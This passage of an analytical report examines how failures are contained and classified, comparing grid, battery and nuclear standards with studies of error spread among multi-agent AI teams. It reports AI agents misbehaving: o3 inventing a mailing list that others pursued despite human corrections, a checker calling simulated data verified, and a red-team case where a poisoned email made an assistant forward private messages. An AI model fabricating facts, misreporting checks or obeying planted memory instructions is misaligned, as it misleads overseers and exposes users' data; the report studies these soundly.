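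The result also depends on whether operators have time to act between losses. At 180 megawatts, losing a second line would put the whole load on the third and trip it. If the operators have time after the first loss to reduce the load to 100 megawatts, the third line stays in service. NERC classifies two losses with time for adjustments between them as a P6 event, which the grid must withstand, and two losses without that time as an "extreme event", for which the requirements are much weaker.

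To pass categories P1 to P7, the grid must remain stable, keep voltages within limits and avoid overloading equipment. Outages must not cascade, and parts of the grid must not break away uncontrollably. ps-wiki's *Cascading* reproduces the official definition of cascading as an uncontrolled series of losses that "cannot be restrained from sequentially spreading beyond an area predetermined by studies". Several lines can therefore fail in a row without counting as a cascade if they stay within an area that planners defined in advance. This is a practical way to judge reach because a simulation may become too unreliable to show where a large blackout would end but can still show that it has spread beyond that area.

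A weakness of the standard is that each planner defines and documents its own criteria for identifying a cascade. ITC Holdings (2025), which plans transmission systems in Michigan and the Midwest, uses two criteria, and meeting either one indicates a cascade. Another company could use stricter or looser criteria, so the same simulated outage might pass in one area and fail in another. Planners must still send their results to their neighbours within 90 days and respond to any comments.

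The list of extreme events includes the loss of every generating unit at a power station, the failure of a large gas pipeline, a successful cyber attack and the shutdown of several nuclear plants because of a design problem they share. If one of these causes a cascade in the simulation, the grid doesn't fail the assessment. The planner has to consider ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, but NERC doesn't require any of them to be carried out. NERC therefore strictly requires containment only for a defined list of faults.

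After a successful assessment, the planner may keep to the existing plan, subject to audits by NERC or a regional body, but receives no certificate. After a failure in categories P0 to P7, the planner must write a corrective action plan, which might include a new line, different protection settings or a temporary operating procedure. Planners may reuse a study only if the system it represents has not materially changed. The study must also be no more than five years old, unless they can justify relying on an older one.

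Version 5.1 remained in force in late August 2026. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) reports that version 5 took effect in July 2023 and that its last requirements become enforceable in July 2029. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) reports that a successor, TPL-001-6, won enough votes on 4 May and that the final ballot closed on 23 July. The new version responds to a FERC order about solar farms, batteries and other equipment that connects to the grid through power electronics. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives 4 November 2026 as the filing deadline. The grid has changed enough that planners need new models, and the accuracy of a simulated containment test is limited by the accuracy of its model.

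### Rating a facility before it opens

The battery and grid tests each check a particular boundary. Other schemes rank facilities by how far harm could reach, and use the rank to decide how much safety work the operator has to do. The US Department of Energy (DOE) sorts its nuclear facilities in this way:

| Hazard category | What an accident could cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | Significant consequences off site |
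| 2 | Significant consequences on site, beyond the immediate area |
| 3 | Significant consequences only in the immediate area |
| Below 3 | Less than category 3 |

The standard DOE-STD-1027, first published in 1992 and revised in 2018, sets out the method. Category 1 is mainly for large reactors. For most other facilities, the analyst compares the amount of each radioactive material with threshold quantities. In the 1992 edition, the category 2 threshold was the amount whose release could give someone 100 metres away a dose of 1 rem, and the category 3 threshold was based on 10 rem at 30 metres. For plutonium-239, the thresholds were 900 grams for category 2 and 8.4 grams for category 3, so a laboratory with 90 grams would be in category 3. If it also held other materials, the analyst would divide the amount of each material by its category 2 threshold and add the results. A total of 1 or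 more would put the laboratory in category 2.

The analyst assigns the category without counting safeguards such as the building's filters or sprinklers, because the category determines how thoroughly the operator must show that those safeguards work. Counting them at this stage would let an operator avoid the analysis by assuming that they work.

An operator can divide a facility into segments and categorise each one separately, but only if the segments are independent, so that no single event, such as an earthquake or a fire, could release material from more than one. Two rooms with 600 grams of plutonium each would be in category 3 if they qualified as separate segments, but together they hold 1,200 grams, which is category 2. To get the lower category, someone has to justify the claim that a release would be contained within one segment.

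The DOE's boundaries would translate fairly easily to AI agents. "Local" could mean one team of agents, "on site" the company that runs them, and "off site" its customers and everyone else. The closest equivalent of the plutonium inventory is probably the agents' permissions, meaning the accounts, files and people they can reach before any monitor intervenes. An agent that can email every customer would be in the top category even if it had never sent a wrong email.

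### Rating an event afterwards

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events after they happen. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990, mainly so that authorities could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident), with 0 for events that have no safety significance. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The names of levels 4 and 5, "accident with local consequences" and "accident with wider consequences", refer to reach.

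Authorities rate each event on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the facility, and the loss of safety layers that would have prevented an accident. The highest of the three ratings counts. An event that harmed nobody but left very few safety layers intact can reach level 3, so the scale includes near misses.

Using the highest rating makes the level easy to misread. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is at level 5 because it badly damaged the reactor core, though little radiation escaped. Someone who knew only the level's name would assume the accident's consequences spread much further than they did.

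Ratings can also change as information comes in. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 5 on 18 March 2011 and raised it to level 7 on 12 April. Japanese authorities estimated at the time that Chernobyl had released roughly ten times as much radioactive material, but both accidents are rated at level 7 because the scale stops there.

A facility's hazard category depends on what could happen there, while an event's rating depends on what did happen. A large reactor belongs in the top hazard category from the day it opens, even if it runs for forty years without an accident. If regulators lowered its category because of its good record, they would relax the requirements that may have produced that record. Regulators can't use an event scale to decide how much evidence a new facility needs, because a new facility has had no events. Anyone drafting a hazard scale for AI, like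 the one proposed in the US in 2026, has to choose between these two purposes or keep two separate scales.

The DOE and INES schemes both mix reach with severity. The DOE counts only "significant" consequences, and INES combines the size of a release with damage inside the plant. For agents, it would be cleaner to record reach as just the outermost boundary that a failure can cross.

### What agents that exchange free text lack

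A containment claim needs a known starting fault, a physical or logical barrier, and a test that someone else can repeat. In the battery test, the fault is a burning enclosure, the barrier is the gap between enclosures, and a written procedure makes the test repeatable. On the grid, the fault is a listed loss of equipment, the barrier is automatic protection, and the test is a simulation that another planner could run with the same data.

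Agents that send one another ordinary sentences partly have the first of these. A tester can choose a false statement, such as "this customer has already paid", plant it in one agent's output and record which other agents act on it. This fault is as well defined as heating a battery cell. But nobody can list every false statement an agent might produce, and the battery fires happened because the real faults differed from the one tested. A tester can partly get around this by assuming that the first agent's output is entirely wrong, which is similar to the approach in the sixth edition of UL 9540A.

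AI systems can also have a repeatable containment test, but its result must be a rate because model outputs are partly random. By the 3/n formula, 300 runs in which a planted statement never crosses the boundary would put its escape rate below 1 per cent. Testing 50 different statements would take 15,000 runs, which is practical in software. The result would apply only to the models, prompts and connections tested, much as a grid study is no longer valid after a material change.

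The main thing these agents lack is a barrier. The gap between two battery enclosures works because it only has to stop heat, and a circuit breaker works because a dangerous current is measurably larger than a normal one. When agents converse, however, false sentences travel through the same channel and in the same form as true ones, and often look just as plausible. A filter that blocked everything doubtful would also block much of the agents' work. The false claim that Xie and colleagues tracked reached most of the agents in every layout.

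A second agent that reads every message is a weak substitute for a barrier, since the same false statement may mislead both agents. A company can do better by replacing sentences with structured fields wherever the work allows it. If one agent can send another only an order number and an amount, an ordinary program can reject an order that doesn't exist or an amount that is too high. A wrong amount below the limit still gets through, but the company knows the most that one message can cost. A tester can send the program a thousand bad orders and count how many it accepts.

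## How errors spread among AI agents: models and measurements

When one agent writes a false sentence, the next agent may ignore it, or the whole team may end up relying on it. Epidemiologists measure how readily a disease spreads with a *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects early in an outbreak. If it is below 1, the outbreak usually dies out. For AI agents, the reproduction number is the average number of other agents that pick up an error from each agent that holds it, early in the error's spread. Knowing this number for a proposed deployment would give a certifier a much better idea of the reach of errors in it.

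### Adoption and correction

Xie and colleagues model how errors spread with two parameters. In each round of messages, an agent that reads an error in another agent's output adopts it with probability β, and an agent that already holds the error drops it with probability δ. Adopting an error means relying on it, so an agent that quotes a false claim to reject it has not adopted it.

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the error. An upstream agent j passes it on with probability βsⱼ and fails to with probability 1 − βsⱼ. If the attempts are independent, multiplying the second probability over all upstream agents gives the chance that every attempt fails. The probability in the next round is therefore

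sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)].

For example, if β is 0.37 and three upstream agents all hold the error, an agent that reads all three adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75 per cent.

While few agents hold the error, two attempts on the same agent seldom coincide, so the bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. The spread then multiplies in each round by approximately

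1 − δ + βρ,

where ρ depends only on the topology. The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means if βρ > δ.

The quantity ρ is the *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix that records which agents read which agents' output. If each agent sends a copy of every note it holds to each agent that reads its output, then throws its own away, ρ is the factor by which the number of notes grows per round, averaged over many rounds. In a fully connected team of five, one note becomes 4, then 16, then 64, so ρ is 4. With a hub and four workers, the count starting from the hub goes 1, 4, 4, 16, 16. It doubles per round on average, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, the single note moves along and drops off the end, so ρ is 0.

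Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to teams of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials per layout:

| Topology | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain ("layered") | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return arrows | 0 to 1.73, depending on a random draw | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |
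| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

In these runs the "error" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as holding it if the exact string appeared in its output. The high coverage shows how readily agents repeat text. A false claim might not spread as far if agents had reason to doubt it.

### An error can cross a network that the threshold would pass

The chain is an exception to the rule. Its arrows run only forward, from the first agent to the fifth, so βρ is 0 and the growth condition fails, yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents. The spectral radius shows whether an error can keep multiplying round after round. An error in a chain can't, because it runs out of agents, but it can still reach all of them before it stops.

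If each agent in a pipeline runs once and adopts the error with probability 0.92, the error reaches the fifth agent with probability 0.92⁴, or 72 per cent. Even in a chain of twenty, it would reach the last agent about one time in five. The spectral radius is also 0 for every other topology without a loop, including the layers of two, two and one agents described earlier. An authority that used βρ < δ as a pass mark would therefore approve almost any pipeline, however readily errors spread through it.

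The condition is hardly more useful when δ is close to 0. An error that agents never drop will exceed the threshold in any topology with a loop, so the test only checks whether the diagram contains a loop. The experiment also made low values of δ more likely, because once all five agents had repeated the codeword, Xie and colleagues counted them as holding it for the remaining rounds. Any later correction could not show up in the data.

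The close fit between model and data is weaker evidence than it looks, because two parameters were fitted to only four points on an average curve for each layout. The fitted model also gives every agent the same probability of holding the codeword at the start, whereas the threshold describes how an error grows from a single agent.

Xie and colleagues present β as a property of the agents, separate from the topology, but it falls from 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads one other, to 0.37 in the fully connected team, where each reads four. This drop may be their most useful result, though they don't emphasise it. Agents may pay less attention to each message when they receive several, though some of the difference could come from the fitting method. Either way, a developer could not safely use β measured in one layout to predict another.

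Xie and colleagues also tested a more realistic error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put the notice in the standing instructions of the first agent to act, in teams of three or four agents built with six common software frameworks. It reached every agent in five of the frameworks and 89 per cent of agents in the sixth, even though some teams included a reviewer. But language models learn to treat standing instructions as authoritative, so this is probably close to the worst case.

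How far a notice spread depended heavily on where it was planted. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a notice planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. Workers apparently accept a coordinator's messages more readily than the coordinator accepts theirs. The model cannot represent this difference because it uses the same β for every arrow. A certificate that limits reach would have to state where the error is assumed to enter.

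### Accuracy needs links, and error control limits them

Removing links between agents can limit the spread of errors, but it also makes it harder for agents to compare answers and correct one another. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, by Niu, Shu and Zhao, proves that containing errors and correcting them can conflict so badly that no topology is acceptable.

In their model, an agent that receives a false claim first holds it without using it, then either rejects it or adopts it and passes it on. An agent that has adopted the claim may later correct itself, and an agent that has corrected itself may lose the correction and become vulnerable again. Let q be the share of exposed agents that adopt the claim, and τ the expected number of times an agent exposes each neighbour before correcting itself. If every agent has k links, the reproduction number is

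R = qτk.

It has the same form as Xie and colleagues' condition. In their model an agent holds an error for 1/δ rounds on average, so the reproduction number is βρ/δ. For the fully connected team this comes to 59, which makes no sense when each agent has only four others to affect. The calculation assumes a supply of unaffected agents that small teams don't have.

To model accuracy, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and those of its neighbours, and that all the answers are independent and have the same probability of being right. An agent with more links then counts more votes, and meeting any accuracy target requires a minimum number of links per agent, k\*.

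The proof combines the two requirements. In a network whose links all run both ways, the spectral radius is never lower than the average number of links per agent. The average can't be lower than the minimum, and the accuracy target requires the minimum to be at least k\*. So every sufficiently accurate network has

R ≥ qτk\*.

If qτk\* is 1 or more, every network that meets the accuracy target also lets errors multiply. If it is below 1, the best design gives every agent exactly k\* links, provided such a network exists.

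Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents that are each right 65 per cent of the time. To be right 90 per cent of the time after voting, each agent needs 17 votes, its own and those of 16 neighbours. That makes 256 links in total, just over half of the 496 possible. With τ at 0.12, the outcome depends on how readily agents adopt errors:

| Share of exposed agents that adopt the error | R with 16 links each | R with all 31 links each | Acceptable number of links |
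|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

The designer could solve the problem in the last row by giving each agent 12 links. R would then be 0.96, and the agents would be right about 87 per cent of the time, a loss of three percentage points. The assumption that agents answer independently is more doubtful. Agents that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of them might never reach 90 per cent accuracy, however many links it had.

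An R below 1 doesn't guarantee containment either. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks, without language models, and counted a cascade whenever at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted the error. When one in three exposed agents adopted it, cascades occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs with 16 links each, where R is 0.64, and in 19.6 per cent with 30 links, where R is 1.2. The risk rose steadily, with no jump at R = 1. The probability of a cascade would be a better measure for a certificate than R, because an authority can set a limit on that probability directly.

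### A fixed message budget

The conflict depends on the assumption that each new link carries as much influence as the existing ones. Suppose instead that every agent has a fixed budget b of total exposure and divides it among its neighbours. With k links, each neighbour gets b/k, and the reproduction number becomes

R = q × (b/k) × k = qb.

The number of links per agent cancels out of R. Niu and colleagues prove this for every topology, including irregular ones, in which each agent sends to at least one other. With a budget of 1.8 and one in three exposed agents adopting the error, R is 0.6 whether the agents have 8 links or 30.

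The topology still affects how the error spreads after the first few steps. When two in three exposed agents adopted the error, R was 1.2 regardless of the number of links, but the share of simulated runs that became cascades varied with that number, from 16 to 28 per cent.

Which assumption fits real agents depends on the software. In a group chat, every member receives each message in full, so adding a reader takes nothing away from the others. A limit of ten direct messages per agent per task is closer to a fixed budget. Readers' attention may also be limited. If it were unlimited, β in Xie and colleagues' fully connected team should have stayed at 0.92, its value in the chain. If each agent had divided the same attention among four messages, β should have fallen to 0.23. The fitted value was 0.37, between the two but closer to the prediction for divided attention.

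A message budget might also reduce the benefit of the links. If an agent sends less to each neighbour, each neighbour may receive less evidence, but the voting calculation still counts every neighbour as a full vote. So we can't conclude from R = qb that adding links has no drawbacks.

### Six agents that followed the rule

Niu and colleagues also tested real language models. Six copies of grok-4.3 answered 36 invented questions with two possible answers, and in each run the experimenters made one agent assert the wrong one. They then counted how many of its immediate neighbours adopted it:

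| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error, on average | Share of exposed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | One third |
| 4 | 1.333 | One third |
| 5 | 1.667 | One third |

The instructions largely determined these figures, although they look like measured reproduction numbers that cross 1 somewhere between two and four links. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, while messages from other agents had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever had the higher stated reliability, or answered "unsure" when they were equal. Two of the six private sources had a reliability below 0.80, so on average a third of the neighbours had to adopt the error. Anyone could have calculated the table in advance by multiplying the number of links by one third.

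The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents when each message keeps its full strength. It doesn't show how easily language models adopt errors when nobody labels their sources. The team was also too small for an epidemic. In the 12 questions that the experimenters followed to the end, the error spread to an average of 1.67 further agents with four or five links, which was every agent whose private source was weak enough for the error to override it. With two links it spread to an average of only one, because agents that did not adopt the error did not pass it on, so it never reached some of the susceptible agents.

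Without reliability labels, agents may *conform*, meaning they give up a correct answer because other agents disagree, without any new evidence. Conformity requires communication, unlike the errors that agents share because they use the same model. It also makes repetition dangerous. If three agents repeat a fourth agent's claim, another agent may take the copies for independent confirmation, although they contain no more evidence than the original. In Xie and colleagues' model, too, each copy is a separate chance for an agent to be persuaded. Software could reduce this problem by recording where each claim came from and showing the three copies as one.

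### Predicting the whole from its parts

Aircraft makers can support claims about very rare failures by combining evidence from separately tested parts. It has been unclear whether this is possible for AI agents, and Reid and colleagues argued that failures do not separate into contributions from individual agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that part of the effect can be separated this way.

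The researchers run a team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. An observer AI model then scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. From about 100 pairs of runs, the researchers estimate how much of a change in its input each agent passes on. They then combine these estimates along the connections between agents to predict the change in the final answer.

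For example, a researcher agent sends notes to a writer and a fact-checker, which both send their output to an editor. A planted error changes the researcher's input by 0.5. If the researcher passes on 80 per cent of any change, its output changes by 0.4. The writer passes on 90 per cent of that change (0.36), and the fact-checker passes on 20 per cent of it (0.08). If the editor gives both equal weight, its input changes by their average, 0.22. If it passes on half of that, the final answer changes by 0.11.

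The actual method does the same with matrices, because it tracks four kinds of error at once and one kind can turn into another. It treats each round of a feedback loop as a separate step, so every finite run becomes a network without loops. This avoids the problem with the spectral radius, because the prediction adds up all the errors that reach the final answer during the run, whether or not an error could circulate forever.

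Yu and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of team, using three models from the Qwen family and questions that require facts from several documents. They measured how well its predictions ranked combinations of team and planted error from least to most affected. The method's rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. Direct regression, which goes straight from the planted error to the final answer, averaged 0.47.

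This is attractive for certification because a developer who replaced the fact-checker could recalculate the result without testing the whole team again. In the example, if the new fact-checker passed on 60 per cent, the final change would rise from 0.11 to 0.15. An authority could also require independent checks at the agents that pass on the most.

However, Yu and colleagues measured each agent inside the team whose behaviour they were predicting. Certifying a team from its parts would require measuring an agent in one team and predicting its effect in another, which they did not do. Xie and colleagues' β varied between layouts, which is a reason to doubt that an agent's response would stay the same in a different team.

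The predictions are also much better at ranking scores than at estimating their size. On the scale from 0 to 1, they were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with about 0.25 for direct regression. They may be good enough to choose the safer of two designs, but they can't show that a design meets a numerical limit. The scores measure how much an answer changes when someone plants an error, and the paper says they are not probabilities of failure.

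The AI observer's scores are another source of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues compared them with the combined judgement of two stronger models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations, and it was weaker for the other two kinds of error. The predictions had used an earlier scoring procedure, so this check doesn't directly validate the 0.84. The comparison also included no human judgements, and the two stronger models could make the same mistakes.

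One result, the accuracy of the final answers, needs no observer. When the experimenters gave the same false information to every agent that received the shared input, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with only 2 to 4 points when they gave it to one agent. Most of these teams therefore stayed fairly accurate despite a single agent's error, whereas Xie and colleagues' codeword reached nearly every agent. An agent loses nothing by repeating a codeword, but a false fact may conflict with a document or be irrelevant to the question. The number of agents that repeat something can therefore be a poor measure of the harm it does.

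### What an amplification factor of 17 measures

A much more alarming number comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and MIT. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, and gave these factors for "error amplification":

| Architecture | Amplification factor |
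|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 |
| Team with a central coordinator | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between workers | 5.1 |
| Fully connected team | 7.8 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 |

Single agents failed on 53 per cent of tasks on average, and independent teams failed on 63 per cent, or 1.2 times as often. The figures of 17 times for independent agents and about four times for agents with a coordinator therefore can't be ratios of failure rates, because both would imply failure on more than 100 per cent of tasks.

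Kim, Gu and colleagues define two factors. The first, which has the large values, estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents generated. The second is the ratio of failure rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their introduction nevertheless attributes the figure of 17.2 to "unchecked error propagation", which invites the misreading.

Errors spreading between agents are also an odd explanation for the figure of 17.2, because the independent agents never communicated. Each worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them, so one agent's error could reach the final answer but not another agent. In the researchers' statistical model of performance, the amplification factor had no significant effect after controlling for the other measures of coordination.

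The failure rates themselves vary far more with the task than with the architecture. The following table covers four of the six benchmarks, with the ratio to a single agent in brackets:

| Task | Single agent fails | Independent agents fail | Team with coordinator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% (0.7) | 37% (0.6) |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 48% | 56% (1.2) | 49% (1.0) |
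| Work at a computer's command line | 66% | 65% (1.0) | 72% (1.1) |
| Making objects step by step in Minecraft | 43% | 83% (1.9) | 72% (1.7) |

Several agents can research different parts of a company's finances at the same time, but they interfere with each other when each step depends on the last. A coordinator improved results on three of these tasks and worsened them on command-line tasks. The failure rates for command-line work would therefore not support a rule that gave credit for having a coordinator based on the figures of 4.4 with one and 17.2 without. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per combination, and all the models date from 2025, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that the ratios can be above or below 1.

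### Five steps from cause to symptom

Planted errors may not behave like the ones that agents make by themselves. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied agents' own errors by tracing 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to where each went wrong. The runs came from two public collections.

The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. The median error then went through five recorded hops before it showed, with a range of two to eight. A hop is any reuse of the false information, whether by another agent or by the same agent consulting its own plan, so five hops do not necessarily mean five agents. Usually, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and somebody acted on it.

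In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checker noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false information. Typically, the coordinator noticed that the team was repeating itself and changed the next action, but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

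The study by Wang and colleagues shows how corrections fail, but it can't show how often, because it looked only at failed runs. Most runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and fixed the error succeeded, so they were left out of the sample. The very low correction rate that the result would imply in the earlier models is therefore not a reliable estimate.

An AI model traced the errors, with one copy reading each run, and nobody measured whether human readers would agree. As a partial check, the model's starting points can be compared with human labels in 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake. The model's starting point was within one step of the human label in 59 per cent of these runs. In 11 runs it came later than the label, which is the more worrying kind of disagreement because an error shouldn't begin after the decisive mistake.

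Human labels can also be wrong. In one part of the collection, a simple text search showed that a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinator in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of these, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. Someone who used these labels to estimate how errors spread would count a software crash as a web-browsing agent's mistake.

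Almost none of the 95 runs affected anything outside the test, so they show how an error spreads through a team of agents but not what happens when it reaches a customer's account.

### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village, a public project by AI Digest, gives several AI agents a shared goal, a computer each and a group chat that human visitors can join. In spring 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people.

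o3 told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look the list up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they went on searching. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk.

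The agents ran for two hours a day, so each ran for about eight hours over the four days. The harm was small, and 23 people still came to the event. But the reach was close to the maximum, because one agent's invention occupied the whole team.

The agents' memories seem to have preserved such errors. AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and record them as facts. An organiser gave the same explanation for the agents' related false belief that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the organiser told them that one of them had probably hallucinated it "and then you all recorded it to your memory."

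Niu and colleagues' model includes what happened to the human corrections. A corrected agent can lose the correction and become vulnerable again, for instance when it reads one of its own old notes or a message from an agent that still believes the claim. Four agents with separate memories can keep reminding one another of the claim in this way. To stop them, an operator would have to correct all the memories at the same time and delete the empty file, whose name made the list look real.

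This is one anecdote about models from 2025, and AI Digest thought o3 made things up more often than the others did. It is still valuable because nobody planted the error and the agents had weeks to spread it or drop it, whereas most of the experiments lasted for a few rounds.

### From a planted error to a failure rate

A planting experiment measures the chance that an error spreads once it exists. A certificate would also need to know how often errors occur.

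Suppose an accounts team writes a wrong amount in one invoice out of 200. The developer plants 300 wrong amounts and finds that 30 of them lead to a wrong payment. The estimated rate of wrong payments is then 1/200 × 1/10, or one invoice in 2,000.

That multiplication is valid only if planted errors get through as often as natural ones, and they may get through less often. An error that one copy of a model makes by itself is likely to look plausible to other copies, whereas those copies may easily reject an error planted by a person. If natural errors got through three times as often as planted ones, the true rate would be about one in 670. The developer could check by tracking natural errors instead, but collecting 300 of them would take about 60,000 invoices, and someone would have to recognise each error.

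For payments, at least, an ordinary program can check for errors by comparing the amount paid with the correct amount in the test data. The developer doesn't need an AI judge, which might miss some errors and make the rate look too low. Tasks whose results software can check are therefore the best place to start, although many jobs that companies give agents, such as writing a report, can't be checked this way.

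Team size is a harder problem because the measurements so far do not show how it affects the spread of errors. Xie and colleagues tested teams of three to five agents and Niu and colleagues tested teams of six, while the simulations of 32 agents used no language models. Larger teams may spread errors further because they have more links, or less far because each message gets less attention. An applicant who wants to certify fifty connected agents would therefore have to plant errors in a team of fifty.

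## What AI failure lists, standards and laws classify now

A certifier can do little with measurements of how errors spread without classes to put them in. Researchers, standards committees and lawmakers have produced many classifications for AI since 2023, some of which lead to a certificate. A simple way to compare them is by what each would record about the same failure.

Suppose a chain of car-repair shops uses a team of agents to buy parts. A stock agent reports that a supplier has recalled a batch of brake pads. The purchasing agent ignores the message and orders 4,000 sets, and a third agent books appointments to fit them. The worst credible effect is a fatal crash. The failure grows over weeks as mechanics fit more pads, and it reaches every customer who gets a set.

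### Catalogues that sort by cause

The best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from Cemri and Pan (2025). It has 14 failure modes in three groups, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. The label "ignored other agent's input" would apply to both the brake-pad order and an order for printer paper that ignored a cheaper brand another agent had found. MAST helps developers work out what to fix, and the two cases may well be alike for that purpose, but an analyst couldn't tell from the label alone which of them might kill someone.

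MAST defines failure as missing the task's objective. Under this definition, a team of agents that books the right flight but emails the customer's passport number to a stranger has not failed.

The usual evidence that MAST's labels are reliable is an agreement score (κ) of 0.88 among three annotators, who labelled only 15 recorded runs. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.88 means that they agree 94 per cent of the time. A language model alone labelled most of the 1,642 runs in the full collection, and its κ with human annotators was 0.77, or about 88 per cent agreement on the same assumption.

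Other language models might have labelled the runs differently. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, three additional judge models each received the system's final answer and the correct one, but their finer failure labels still differed. Each language model tested also tended to fail in its own way, so a company that switched models couldn't rely on its old figures for how often each failure mode occurs.

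### How complete is the list?

Aviation's limit for each catastrophic condition works only if somebody has listed the conditions, so a certifier would want to know how many failures a catalogue leaves out. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels and reports how many of the labels turn up in smaller random samples:

| Failed runs in the sample | Share of the 26 labels found |
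|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

The last figure had to be 100 per cent because the labels came from those runs, so it doesn't rule out a 27th kind of failure. A developer has to examine about 30,000 failed runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a kind of failure that accounts for one in 10,000 of them, by the same reasoning as the 3/n formula. If the system fails on one task in 100, that means running about 3 million tasks.

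Broad groups of failures are much easier to find than specific ones. Samples of 50 runs contained all 17 of the catalogue's broader categories. An authority would therefore do better to set requirements for broad groups than to demand a complete list of specific failures, although this does not solve the problem that a rare failure can be the worst one.

Catalogues also depend on the kind of system their compilers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace and a program that coordinates them. When each agent keeps its own context and acts for a different person or company, some MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise, others change their meaning, and new ones appear. For example, a buyer's agent might not tell the seller's agent the highest price the buyer would pay. Under MAST,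 this could count as withholding information, but it is what the buyer wants. To rate the severity of such a failure, an analyst first has to decide whose loss counts.

### Catalogues that mention spread

Security catalogues mostly sort failures by the weakness an attacker uses. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find flaws, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. It separates safety failures from security failures, and failures new to agents from those older AI systems already had. It describes the possible effects of each failure but does not rank them. In the team's case study, an email poisoned an assistant's memory so that it would forward private messages to an attacker. The attack worked 40 per cent of the time, and more than 80 per cent of the time after the team added one line telling the assistant to check its memory before replying.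 A failure rate would therefore have to be recorded for each configuration rather than for each type of failure in a catalogue.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that lists software security weaknesses, comes closer to recording spread. Its top ten risks for agents include "Cascading Failures" (entry ASI08), which an October 2025 draft, *ASI08*, defines as a single error that passes from one agent to another and leads to "compound failures and system-wide harm". When the final list came out, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) described the entry in one sentence, about false signals that spread through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". It gives a real incident for six of the ten risks, but not for this one.

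The definition covers both growth and reach, but it has no scale for either. A wrong order that reaches two agents in a month and one that reaches 500 in a minute would both be classified as ASI08. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention a separate scoring standard for AI vulnerabilities, which may eventually fill part of that gap.

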